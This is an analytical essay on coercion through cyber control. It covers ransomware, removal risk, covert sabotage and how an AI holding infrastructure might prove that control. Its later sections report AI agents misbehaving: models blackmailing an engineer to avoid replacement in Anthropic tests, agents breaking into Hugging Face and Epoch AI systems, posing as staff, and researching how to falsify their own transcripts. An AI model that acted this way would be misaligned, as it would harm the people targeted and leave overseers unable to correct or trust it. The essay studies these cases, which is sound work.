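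To tell which side proof helps, researchers would need to record for each chat whether the victim asked for proof, what kind it received, and what each side was offering just before and just after. The timing is essential because a victim that leaves after five messages has probably seen no proof and won't pay, so comparing all victims who saw proof with all who didn't would make proof look more persuasive than it is. It would be fairer to compare only victims who were still negotiating at the same point, with and without proof.

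Researchers should also compare chats from the same group. Akira's victims paid in 33% of its 61 chats, while LockBit 3.0's paid in 7% of its 45. If Akira also gives proof more often, pooling the two groups could make proof appear to cause a difference that may come from Akira's pricing or reputation. But splitting the chats by group leaves small samples. Even if a study used all 237 chats and half included proof, it could reliably detect only a difference in payment rates of at least about 17 percentage points. Changes in the offers within each chat might reveal smaller effects.

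Transcripts also rarely show whether the victim had backups or what it found in its logs, and the public ones come from prominent groups. Police and response firms hold some of the missing information, but only one member of the Dutch team had full access to their reports. A response firm could run a cleaner test by randomly deciding whether its negotiators ask for a full file list before or after the first counteroffer, when the order poses no extra risk to the client. With enough cases, a consistent difference in what clients paid would probably be due to when they saw the list.

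## Whether showing control gives the defender the means to end it

Criminals still have the files they stole after sending the victim a list of them, though the list may reveal that the files are worthless. But a government that shows a rival how it could black out the rival's cities may lose the ability to do it, because engineers can repair the flaw it revealed. Scholars of coercion, the use of threats to change another party's behaviour, have argued about this problem for more than a decade, mostly with states in mind.

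The removal risk is the chance that demonstrating control lets the defender end it. Conventional weapons rarely carry this risk. As Neuman and Poznansky (2016) point out in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, a state can parade a missile or fly a new jet at an air show, and its rivals can see roughly what the weapon would do to them. But if a state threatens to attack the flood gates of a particular dam through a computer network, the dam's operators will probably strengthen the system or take it offline.

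### Why cyber threats are hard to show

*Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (Libicki, 2013), a report for the office of the US Secretary of Defense, assumes that deterrence requires other countries to have a good idea of the reprisals they could face, but argues that cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate in this way. *Hacking for Changing* (Harris, 2013) says that brandishing a capability should declare that it exists, suggest that its owner might use it in a particular situation, and indicate that it would really hurt.

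The most obvious way to show control over a rival's system is to break in and leave a "calling card" for its leaders to find. The card proves that someone got in, but not that the intruder could make the system fail, because causing a failure takes a thorough understanding of the system.

*Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (Libicki, 2018) extends the comparison with conventional weapons. A missile threatens everything within its range, but a cyberattack capability works against one system and depends on that system's vulnerabilities and how it is run. Even the attacker can't be sure of the capability before getting inside, and defenders may not know how exposed they are until someone tests them. The best proof would be an attack on a real foreign system, but deterrence is meant to make such attacks unnecessary. If two threats have the same expected size, Libicki thinks the more predictable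 one deters better, because leaders tempted to act aggressively can tell themselves that the other one won't work.

He also argues that, in the long run, a cyber threat can achieve no more than the cost of reducing the risk to a tolerable level. If an attack would cost a power company $50 million and protection would cost $8 million, the company shouldn't give up much more than $8 million to avoid the attack, however convincing the demonstration. This limit applies only if the party under threat can pay for the defence. Libicki notes that a country's leaders might pay $2 to escape the blame for an attack on a private network whose owners won't spend $1 to protect it.

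Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, compare cyber operations with the classic requirements for coercion. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, write that these require the target to know that it is being harmed because of something it does, and that the harm will stop if it changes course. Citing work by Poznansky and Perkoski, they add that covert action fails these requirements almost by definition. Borghard and Lonergan largely conclude that coercion is less likely to work in cyberspace for this kind of reason, and Libicki reads their case as depending on how hard it is to know how much one country can hurt another. In a later article, *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan add that a state may not have a usable capability when it wants one.

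### When a demonstration strengthens a threat

A simple calculation shows when a demonstration is worth the risk. It is only an illustration, and none of these writers proposes it. Let *p* be the probability the target gives to the capability before any demonstration, *r* the removal risk, and *H* the harm if the sender carries out the threat. Before the demonstration, the target expects refusal to cost it *pH*. Suppose the demonstration removes all doubt about the capability but gives the target a chance *r* of ending it. The expected harm is then (1 − *r*)*H*, so the demonstration strengthens the threat only if:

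1 − *r* > *p*

The removal risk has to be below 0.7 if *p* is 0.3, and below 0.2 if *p* is 0.8. The table uses a harm of $10 million.

| Removal risk | Expected harm after the demonstration | Target that expected $3 million (*p* = 0.3) | Target that expected $8 million (*p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $9 million | Threat is stronger | Threat is stronger |
| 0.5 | $5 million | Threat is stronger | Threat is weaker |
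| 0.9 | $1 million | Threat is weaker | Threat is weaker |

A sender with a strong reputation therefore has the least to gain from a demonstration. Libicki thinks the US arsenal already looks impressive because of Edward Snowden's leaks and Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. An unknown group has more reason to risk a demonstration. But *p* has to refer to the system under threat, and a country that is sure of American skill in general may still doubt that the Americans can get into its power grid.

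The calculation assumes that the target does nothing until it sees a demonstration. *The Political Economy of Ransomware* (Jun, 2021) reports that in 2014 North Korea threatened to attack South Korea's power plants unless the South met its demands by Christmas. The threat alone led the South to lock the plants down, monitor them around the clock and hold drills. Suppose precautions like these halve the chance that an attack would succeed. A target with a *p* of 0.8 then expects only 40% of the harm, and a demonstration helps the sender as long as the total removal risk, including the effect of those precautions, stays below 0.6. The sender therefore has less to lose from a demonstration once a threat has put the defender on alert.

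Defence also costs money. If *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, the table shows a weaker threat. But if the target has to spend $4 million for that 50% chance of ending the sender's control, refusing costs it $4 million plus an expected $5 million, more than the $8 million it expected at first. The expense matters only if the target could avoid it by giving in, but most organisations that learn of a serious flaw will repair it whatever they decide about the demand.

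The target acts on its own estimate of *r*, which may be wrong. If it mistakenly believes it has removed the intruder, it will refuse, and the sender then has to do the damage without getting what it asked for. The calculation also holds willingness constant and leaves out any capability the sender has beyond the one on display. Neuman and Poznansky's argument depends on relaxing both assumptions.

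### Giving up one flaw to suggest others

Neuman and Poznansky imagine a state that sends a private demand to another country's leaders, along with details of a flaw in that country's systems. They mainly have in mind zero-days, which are flaws the defender hasn't discovered. The sender doesn't exploit the flaw and the target can repair it, so the removal risk for that flaw is close to 1, and the threat comes from whatever else the sender may have.

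They think the target can be reasonably sure that the remaining weapons are at least as damaging as the one it has seen. How sure it can be depends on which senders would give a flaw away. Suppose the target believes there is a 50% chance that the sender has no usable flaws, a 20% chance that it has exactly one, and a 30% chance that it has several. It starts out 50% sure that the sender can hurt it. If only senders with several flaws would give one away, the target becomes 100% sure once it receives one. If a sender with a single flaw would also give it away, to look stronger than it is, the target becomes only 60% sure (0.3/0.5).

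Giving a flaw away can even make the sender's threat less credible. Suppose the target thinks there is a 40% chance that the sender has no flaws to exploit, a 40% chance that it has one and a 20% chance that it has more. The target is then 60% sure that the sender can do harm. If senders with one flaw and senders with more would both give one away, the target is only 33% sure afterwards, because the sender has probably just used up its only weapon. Neuman and Poznansky say that only states with large and varied arsenals can spare a flaw, which would rule out this bluff by a state with only one. But such a state loses very little by giving its flaw away if it never expected to use it.

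Giving up a flaw may also show resolve. Neuman and Poznansky describe it as a "sunk cost" and mention the work that went into Stuxnet and into the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which took months of planning. But the loss that matters is whatever the sender could still have done with the flaw. A sender loses little by revealing a flaw that the software's maker is about to fix, even if it cost millions to find, and the target usually can't tell how long the flaw would have stayed useful.

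The choice of flaw can convey how much the dispute matters to the sender. A flaw that could block access to a database suggests a minor interest, while one that could cut off a region's power and water suggests a serious interest. Neuman and Poznansky add that the most damaging flaws should be especially meaningful because few states have many of them. This is hard to reconcile with their first argument, because a sender that reveals a rarer flaw seems to care more but is less likely to have another as good.

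They acknowledge several risks. Weapons often share the same means of entry, so revealing the flaw one weapon uses could disable others. They hope that custom-made tools will reduce this problem, and quote Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said attackers often need a tool handcrafted for the target. But a tool made for one target is weaker evidence of what the sender could do to another. The target might also misread the message. And no cyber threat will win a very large concession; they write that Taiwan, for example, isn't likely to give up its sovereignty to prevent a train derailment.

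Unlike a demonstration attack, private disclosure does no damage, so the target's leaders face less public pressure to retaliate. If they decide to give in, they can explain the change of policy however they like.

### When the harm has already started

Jun argues that ransomware avoids the trade-off between proof and secrecy. The criminals need to stay hidden only until they run the encryption. After that, the locked files are the proof, and repairing the flaw that let them in doesn't unlock anything. The criminals still have to show that they hold the key, but where each file has its own key, a test decryption lets the victim recover only the sample.

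Ransomware also meets both requirements for coercion that Vićić and colleagues describe. The victim learns from the ransom note what is causing the harm and what will end it.

Jun sees two further advantages in encryption. First, it costs the attacker nothing to leave a company's servers encrypted, whereas an army besieging a city pays for every day of the siege and can reconsider each day, so the city may hope to outlast it. Second, encryption is reversible, unlike bombing or programs that wipe computers. If an attacker destroys 10 of a company's 100 servers every day, giving in after six days can save only 40 of them. If the attacker encrypts all 100 on the first day, giving in after six days can still restore them all, although the company has lost six days of business.

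Jun accepts that the promise to restore the files is still a problem, but she thinks it has technical solutions, such as test decryption and automatic release of the key on payment. The criminals could also show the victim how they got in, or even supply security patches, as evidence that they won't attack again. A state that revealed its way in would lose its threat, but a ransomware group loses very little, because its leverage is the key. That probably explains why Akira was willing to include a report on the network's weaknesses in the package it offered in February 2026. Such a report is weak evidence that the group won't return, since the network may have other flaws.

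Jun's argument covers only encryption that has already happened. A group that threatens to encrypt a company's servers next week has the same problem North Korea had in 2014, because the company can disconnect the servers or make fresh backups. This makes encryption much better for forcing a concession than for deterring an action, since a deterrent threat has to work before anyone does any harm. Even after encryption, a victim with good backups can end the extortionist's control without the key, but it could do that without a test decryption too, so the demonstration adds almost nothing to the risk of removal.

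Jun expects states to use the method for political ends. In January 2021 Iran seized a South Korean tanker and demanded $7 billion in frozen funds. South Korea released $1 billion in exchange for the crew. Jun suggests that a state could get similar results by encrypting a factory, a power plant or a pipeline, perhaps to make an American ally stop enforcing sanctions, though not to make a country surrender. Her examples of successful encryption are criminal, including the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which paid nearly $5 million in May 2021. She finds no fundamental difference between states and criminals that would undermine the method, but in practice a government can retaliate against a state with more than a police investigation. Jun answers, correctly, that fear of retaliation hasn't stopped states from launching more destructive attacks, but those attacks didn't require the victim to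 agree to a deal.

### Coercion that depends on secrecy

Vićić and colleagues consider a cyber capability that helps a state get its way only while the target doesn't notice it. In their model, one state openly threatens sanctions to make another abandon a project, such as a nuclear programme, and may also secretly sabotage the project's test results. The sabotage makes the project look less likely to succeed than it is, but does no physical damage.

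Let *b* be the project's true chance of success, *V* the value of success and *S* the cost of the sanctions. The target would carry on if it knew that *bV* was greater than *S*, but it sees only an apparent chance of success, θ. Without sabotage θ equals *b*. With sabotage it equals *b*/(1 + γ), where γ measures how badly the sabotage distorts the results. If *q* is the probability that the sender is capable of sabotage, and only capable senders use it, the target in the paper estimates its chance of success as:

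θ(1 + *q*γ)

The paper writes this in terms of *p*, which there means the opposite probability, that the sender has low capability.

Suppose the sanctions would cost 30% of the project's value, and sabotage makes the chance of success look half as high as it is (γ = 1). If sabotage were impossible, the target would give up whenever its true chance of success was below 30%. The table shows how this threshold changes.

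| Target's belief that the sender can sabotage (*q*) | Threshold when the sender sabotages | The same, if poor results also raise suspicion | Threshold when the sender can't sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 51% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 36% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 31% | 16% |

The second and fourth columns use the paper's formula, which leaves *q* unchanged when the target sees poor results, even though sabotage makes poor results more likely. The third column corrects this, on the assumption that every true chance of success was equally likely at the start. The correction makes sabotage less useful but doesn't remove the advantage.

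Sabotage works best against a target that doesn't expect it. As *q* approaches 100%, the threshold returns to 30% and the sender gains nothing. But the sender can't stop sabotaging, because the target would then allow for sabotage that wasn't happening and become overconfident. A sender that can't sabotage does worse if the target suspects that it can, since the target will blame real failures on sabotage. Vićić and colleagues advise states to be cautious about claiming capabilities they don't have. In ordinary deterrence, an exaggerated reputation would usually help.

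Vićić and colleagues' main case is Stuxnet. By some estimates, up to 10% of Natanz's centrifuges would have failed in normal operation, but during the sabotage the rate may have passed 20%, while the instruments showed nothing wrong. Iran fired some of its nuclear scientists. Vićić and colleagues suggest that doubts about the nuclear programme helped make Iran willing to negotiate. The timing roughly fits, but they accept that nobody can know what would have happened without Stuxnet. Stuxnet also broke centrifuges, so the effect of doubt can't be separated from the effect of damage. And Iran didn't sign the nuclear agreement until 2015, about five years after Stuxnet was discovered.

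The evidence from after the discovery fits the model better. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, Iran immediately blamed Israel, and Iranian officials suggested that a blackout there in 2021 might have been sabotage. North Korea may be another example, though experts disagree about whether the United States ever seriously tried to sabotage its missiles. After several failed tests, Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage, and he continued to honour his missile scientists with rallies and new apartments.

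Extortionists can't keep their sabotage secret, because they have to tell victims about the harm in order to charge for ending it. A state that backs its demand with the threat of sanctions never has to reveal its sabotage.

### Four kinds of control

The risk of removal depends mostly on the kind of control the attacker has. The table compares four kinds, and the ratings in its last column are rough judgements.

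| Kind of control | What a demonstration discloses | What the defender can then do | Removal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A held key | That the attacker can unlock the sample | Restore from backups or look for a flaw in the encryption, as it could before | Very low |
| Stolen data | Some of what the attacker copied | Warn the people affected and change exposed passwords, but not recall the copies | Very low |
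| A hidden flaw | Where the flaw is, or which system to inspect | Repair the flaw or disconnect the system | High |
| Continuing access | That someone is inside, and often what they can reach | Search for the intruder, isolate machines and rebuild them | Low to high |

If the attacker holds a decryption key and *r* is 0.01, a test decryption strengthens the threat unless the victim was already more than 99% sure that the attacker could unlock the files. If the attacker relies on a hidden flaw and *r* is 0.9, a demonstration helps only if the target had thought it less than 10% likely that the attacker had the capability, or if the demonstration makes the target worry about other flaws.

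When attackers prove they hold stolen data, the proof can help the defender reduce the harm without ending the attackers' control of the data. A company that learns from a sample that criminals have its customers' passwords can reset them all, which makes the stolen copies nearly useless, but it can't reset medical histories.

A hidden flaw is easy to confuse with continuing access. According to the National Academies, a cyberattack needs a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload, which does the damage. They add that some cyber weapons work only once or a few times. But an intruder who used a flaw to get in and then stole an administrator's password may still have access after the company repairs the flaw. The defender has to find every route the intruder could use, and usually can't be certain it has found them all.

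An intruder's risk of losing continuing access also depends on how it proves that access, because a more precise demonstration usually tells the defender more about where to look. Quoting an internal email shows that someone read it, possibly weeks ago. Switching off a machine is much better proof of current control, but it gives investigators a specific machine and time to start from.

A defender that can't find the intruder may still be able to disconnect the network. Libicki reports an argument by Lindsay and Gartzke that this limits cyber coercion in general, because a target can always disconnect if the threat becomes unbearable. Libicki replies that disconnecting does more harm every year as organisations depend more on their networks. Each point can be true of different targets, since a factory that can run by hand for a week can disconnect with little disruption, but a payments company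 would have to stop its own business.

### Where the writers really disagree

The apparent conflict between Jun and the sceptics comes mostly from these differences. Libicki writes about reprisals that a state might carry out later, which usually depend on hidden flaws or access, while Jun writes about encryption that has already happened. Ransomware disproves the claim that all coercion in cyberspace is weak, but it doesn't make threatening a power grid with an attack next month any easier. The summary of Jun's talk in UMD College of Information's *Sociotechnical Cybersecurity Speaker Series* (2023) comes close to this view, describing cyber coercion as relying on "situational variables, not universal features".

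Libicki's ceiling also applies to ransomware, since good backups limit what a victim should pay for a decryption key. Jun would probably agree, because she recommends subsidising backups where possible.

There is disagreement over whether a state should advertise its capabilities or hide them. A reputation for sabotage might deter a rival from attacking, but it would also make the rival more likely to recognise hidden sabotage of its own weapons programme. A government can't get the full benefit of both deterrence and hidden sabotage against the same rival, so the choice depends on whether it is more worried about the rival's attacks or its weapons programme.

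The writers also disagree about what a target learns from seeing a single flaw. Neuman and Poznansky expect it to infer that the attacker has a larger arsenal, while Libicki's account suggests that it may learn little about its other systems and that optimistic leaders will dismiss what it does learn. Evidence could settle this, but Neuman and Poznansky give no example of a state that has revealed a flaw to make a threat. Such a case might have gone unreported, since neither government would have had much reason to disclose it if the target quietly gave in.

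## Whether an AI holding infrastructure could prove its control

Suppose a sender claiming to be an AI system tells a regional power company that it controls the company's substations and will cut the power unless the company meets its demands. A water utility or the owner of a large computing network could receive a similar threat. No such case is on public record as of early December 2026, and no published analysis appears to address how an AI would prove this kind of control. The arguments below about isolation, multiple access points and single-site demonstrations therefore come from coercion theory.

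### What the operator would need to know

| Question | Evidence that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the control real? | Equipment operates at a time the sender named beforehand | Whether an insider operated it |
| How far does it extend? | Traces of the sender on a system that controls many sites | Sites where nobody has found any traces |
| Would it survive the operator's response? | Activity that continues after the operator cuts outside connections | Access that the sender hasn't used |
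| Is the sender what it says it is? | Records from the developer of the AI or from the computers it runs on | Whether a person gave it instructions |

An outage is poor evidence of control if the sender of a demand claims it only afterwards. In November 2026, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase all had disruptions. The US homeland security secretary said that a contact of his suspected "SI", or superintelligence, but that he himself was 98% certain the disruptions were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the aviation problem came from a router installation, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft a network-capacity problem. A hoaxer could have sent any of these organisations a demand that week and cited news of the disruption as proof of control.

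An accurate prediction is much better evidence. If a breaker trips unexpectedly about once a year, the chance of a trip in a particular ten-minute window is about 1 in 53,000. If the operator puts the odds that the sender has control at only 1 to 1,000, and the breaker then trips in the window the sender named, the odds rise to about 53 to 1, a probability of 98%. The calculation assumes that a sender with control would always succeed in tripping the breaker. It also assumes that nobody had scheduled work on the breaker, since an insider might know about the work and predict the trip from it.

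The operator should also confirm the event by a route that the sender can't influence, such as a phone call to someone at the substation. The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on a laboratory copy of a manufacturing plant's control network. In one run, a model recognised that it could send commands to the controllers and also "make the operator screens lie", according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). A false screen can hide a real loss of control, or make a sender that controls only the display appear to control the plant.

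Identity is harder to establish than control. In October 2026 the company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents the impossible task of finding the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. About 40 of the agents began probing the real website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff and received 487 messages within three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that Epoch had not verified this independently. Epoch had thousands of requests and hundreds of messages to examine, but still depended on Trajectory Labs to tell it which model had sent them.

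Whether the sender is an AI or a person affects what the operator can do. If the sender is an agent running on a developer's computers, the developer can switch it off and read its records. If it is a person pretending to be an AI, the police may be able to make an arrest. Speed and fluent writing don't distinguish the two, since human criminals now use AI for much of the same work.

### Isolation and manual operation in Ukraine

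The strongest reason to think an AI would lose control of equipment by visibly demonstrating that control is that software needs a connection to the equipment it operates. Staff can cut the connection, go to the site and work the switches by hand. Because isolating the equipment is disruptive, they might hesitate to do it if they had only received a message, but they would have a strong reason to do it if a breaker opened by itself.

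The attack on Ukraine's grid on December 23, 2015 is a good test of this argument. Intruders opened breakers at three regional distribution companies within about 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, based its report *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations because it could not examine the technical evidence itself. Lee, Assante and Conway (2016) published a technical study, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, for the SANS Institute and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

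Both accounts support the case for manual operation. The companies switched to manual control and restored power within about six hours, even though the intruders had apparently been preparing for at least six months. But two months later the companies were still running under constrained conditions, because the intruders had wiped computers and damaged the equipment that let control rooms operate substations remotely.

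The operator's losses can therefore continue after the attacker has lost control. If an outage costs $1 million an hour and staff restore power in six hours, the operator loses $6 million. If manual operation then costs an extra $100,000 a day for 60 days, the total doubles to $12 million.

Neither account mentions a demand. By damaging the remote-control equipment, the intruders also destroyed their own means of operating those substations. That suits sabotage better than extortion, because an extortionist needs to be able to stop the harm if the victim complies. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that operators can recover by hand from a one-off attack, but weaker evidence about an opponent that is trying to keep its control.

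The lesson also does not apply equally to all other infrastructure. Manual operation needs trained staff, manual controls and enough people to reach every site, and a highly automated grid may lack some of these. A water utility may have hours of supply in its reservoirs while staff open valves by hand. A computing network has no manual mode, so isolating it stops the service to customers, although it may also stop an AI running on the same machines.

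If the sender claims to have copies of itself elsewhere, that claim needs its own evidence. A copy in another country can't operate a pumping station that has no outside connection, but it could still release stolen data or attack another target.

### What many access points are worth

An attacker with access to 20 substations can reveal one and still threaten the other 19. This argument is somewhat stronger for an AI system, because one operator can run many agents at once at little cost. In a campaign that began in September 2026, a hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites and breached those of more than 100 companies. HuffPost Greece's *Reuters* relays an estimate that the computing cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per breach.

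The number of access points matters less than whether the operator can find them all at once. Suppose that, after the demonstration, the operator has a 50% chance of finding and closing each of the other 19. If those chances are independent, the attacker has about a 98% chance of keeping between 5 and 14. If all 19 depend on the same stolen account or gateway, the attacker has a 50% chance of keeping them all and otherwise keeps none. An operator that sees one demonstration should therefore look first for what the affected site has in common with the others.

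Recent campaigns suggest that attackers often share weaknesses too. The hacker with more than 100 victims ran the agents on an open-source platform called Cairn and left it exposed to the internet, where a researcher could watch the attacks in real time. An attacker who targeted the AI company Perplexity in the autumn of 2026 also used Cairn and left more than 10,000 files open to anyone. Perplexity found the files during the attack, learned from them that the agent had been attacking other companies, and warned two it could identify. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the agent had got much further at those two. Better-run campaigns are less likely to be discovered, so these cases probably exaggerate how easy such intrusions are to find.

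Many of the breaches also gave the attacker less than one might infer from the count. The appliance company SharkNinja, one of the victims, said the attack had affected only a secondary page with product manuals. Another, the engine maker Cummins, was investigating an attack on an outside contractor's site. Access to a hundred company websites like these doesn't imply access to any control system.

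The Ukrainian grid is better evidence for the value of many access points. ICS-CERT reported that intruders had also entered three other organisations without affecting their operations. In December 2016, almost a year after the first attack, another cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time through the national transmission company. US prosecutors later charged the same group of Russian military officers over both attacks. Three companies had recovered from the first attack, but the country's grid was still under threat.

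### What one site shows about the rest

A demonstration at one site can persuade an operator that the sender controls something while giving little evidence of how far that control extends. Suppose a company with 40 substations starts with these estimates, and the sender then picks a substation and opens a breaker there.

| Possibility | Before the demonstration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The sender controls nothing | 80% | 0% |
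| It controls one substation | 14% | 70% |
| It controls all 40 | 6% | 30% |

The chance that the sender controls all 40 substations has risen from 6% to 30%, which is serious, but it rose only because the demonstration ruled out a bluff. Control of one substation is still a little over twice as likely as control of all 40, because a sender in either position could have opened the breaker.

A ransomware victim can deal with this problem by choosing the test files at random. A power company can't sensibly ask the sender to black out randomly chosen towns, because every successful test would be a real attack on its customers. It has to investigate for itself how much the sender controls.

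Investigators would learn most from how the command reached the breaker. In the Booz Allen laboratory, access to a single gateway gave the model a route to all 14 industrial devices connected to it, including every programmable controller the model had identified. If investigators trace a command to such a gateway, they should take the claim about other sites much more seriously, but they can also cut the connection at that one place. If they trace it to equipment inside one substation, they have learned little about the other 39.

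The extent of a breach can remain in dispute even after a cooperative investigation. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral claimed that its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to find routes to sensitive information at Anthropic, including salaries and internal messages. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that Anthropic confirmed access only to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. The two accounts differed greatly even though Cathedral had told Anthropic what it found and both sides had records.

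### Why zero-knowledge proofs suit keys better than power grids

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Such a proof seems to avoid the removal risk, because the sender could prove it has access without showing where.

This works well for a cryptographic key. In one standard scheme, everyone knows two numbers, *g* and *y*, and the prover claims to know a secret number *x* for which *y* = *g*^*x*. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work out *x* from *y*. Each round has three steps.

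1. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*^*r*.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for either *r* or *r* + *x*.
3. The verifier checks the answer. If it asked for *r*, then *g* raised to the answer must equal *t*. If it asked for *r* + *x*, the result must equal *t* × *y*.

Someone who doesn't know *x* can prepare for only one of the two questions, so they pass each round half the time. Their chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. The verifier learns nothing about *x*, because in each round it sees either a random number or *x* hidden by a random number.

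An extortionist could use a proof of this kind to show that it holds the private key matching the public key in its ransomware. Test decryption already shows this in a way the victim can understand, and also shows that at least one file is intact. The proof's one advantage would be that the extortionist wouldn't need to unlock anything.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a sender has a key, but not that it controls a physical system, because the proof needs a precise mathematical statement to check, such as *y* = *g*^*x*. No equation connects a public number to the claim that a sender can open a breaker. The sender could prove that it knows the password for the breaker's controller, but the breaker might still not open because it is jammed or an engineer has switched it to local control.

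A proof of control over infrastructure can also go out of date. The verifier's coin tosses show that the prover knows the secret now, and the prover will still know it tomorrow. That is enough for encrypted files, because the victim can't change the key needed to decrypt them. But no proof can guarantee that the secret will keep working on a power grid, because the operator can change the password or unplug the controller an hour later.

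The proof conceals the password, but the operator has to know what statement is being proved in order to check it. If the statement is that the sender has the password for a particular controller, the operator knows which password to replace. A vaguer statement would reveal less, but it would also give the operator less reason to believe in a threat to any particular site.

Engineers could fit meters that sign their readings cryptographically, which would let a sender prove facts about those readings. The proof would still depend on the meters being accurate and free from tampering, and it would cover only what had already happened.

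### Blackmail in Anthropic's experiments

The best-known evidence that an AI system might make threats on its own behalf comes from tests in which the threat needed no separate proof. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It was also instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

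The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the model did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

A message describing the affair proves that the sender knows about it, and the engineer is one of the few people who can confirm that the description is true. But the message doesn't prove that the model can still carry out the threat, because a model that has only drafted its emails loses its leverage if someone switches it off before it sends them.

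Control of infrastructure is harder to prove in words. Listing the devices on a water company's network shows that the sender, or its source, has seen a list of them, but not that the sender can control them.

Anthropic followed this with a study of 16 models from several developers. VentureBeat reports that leading models blackmailed at rates of 65% to 96% when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that the situation was a test. The gap suggests that models may behave worse when they think the stakes are real, but it may partly reflect other differences between the runs, because the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random.

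None of these rates predicts how often an AI would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. In the first test, Anthropic deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The tests show that several companies' models would make a threat when they had the means and their alternatives were poor. They don't show whether a model could take over a system, keep control of it and convince the owner that it had control.

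### AISI's network tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced AI models break into simulated networks. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model failed to finish Cooling Tower, a test built around industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to them.

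AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is more relevant to infrastructure, but neither network had active defenders.

AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates the office and research networks of a fictional company, not a power grid. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra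 and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results give an operator less reason to dismiss a claim on the grounds that an AI couldn't break in, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could keep its access. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and although the network had automated protection, no person or AI system was responding to the attack. A router error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test ended once the models had recovered one administrator's credential, so they never had to keep their access while someone tried to remove them.

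Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't provide evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he advises organisations to make sure they can isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running. An operator that has practised this can respond to a demonstration of control with a familiar procedure.

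### AI agents in real systems

AI agents entered or attacked real systems several times in 2026, mostly during tests that went wrong. The table lists the main cases and whether published accounts describe a demand.

| Case | What the agents were after | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Information about how a test was scored | None reported |
| AISI's tests, July | A solution to a cyber challenge | None reported |
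| Anthropic's tests, April to July | A solution to a cyber challenge | None reported |
| JadePuffer, July | Money for a human operator | Ransom |
| Epoch AI, October | Answers to problems that did not exist | Requests for data under false names, but no reported threat |
| Perplexity, October to November | Access to AI models | None reported |

The largest case involved OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, thinks they mainly wanted to understand the program that scored their test.

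Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until three days later. An operator facing a demand might therefore have to respond before learning whose system was involved. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, so a developer's records would need checking against network logs from another source. Hundreds of agents were involved, so an operator couldn't assume that one agent's promise would bind the rest.

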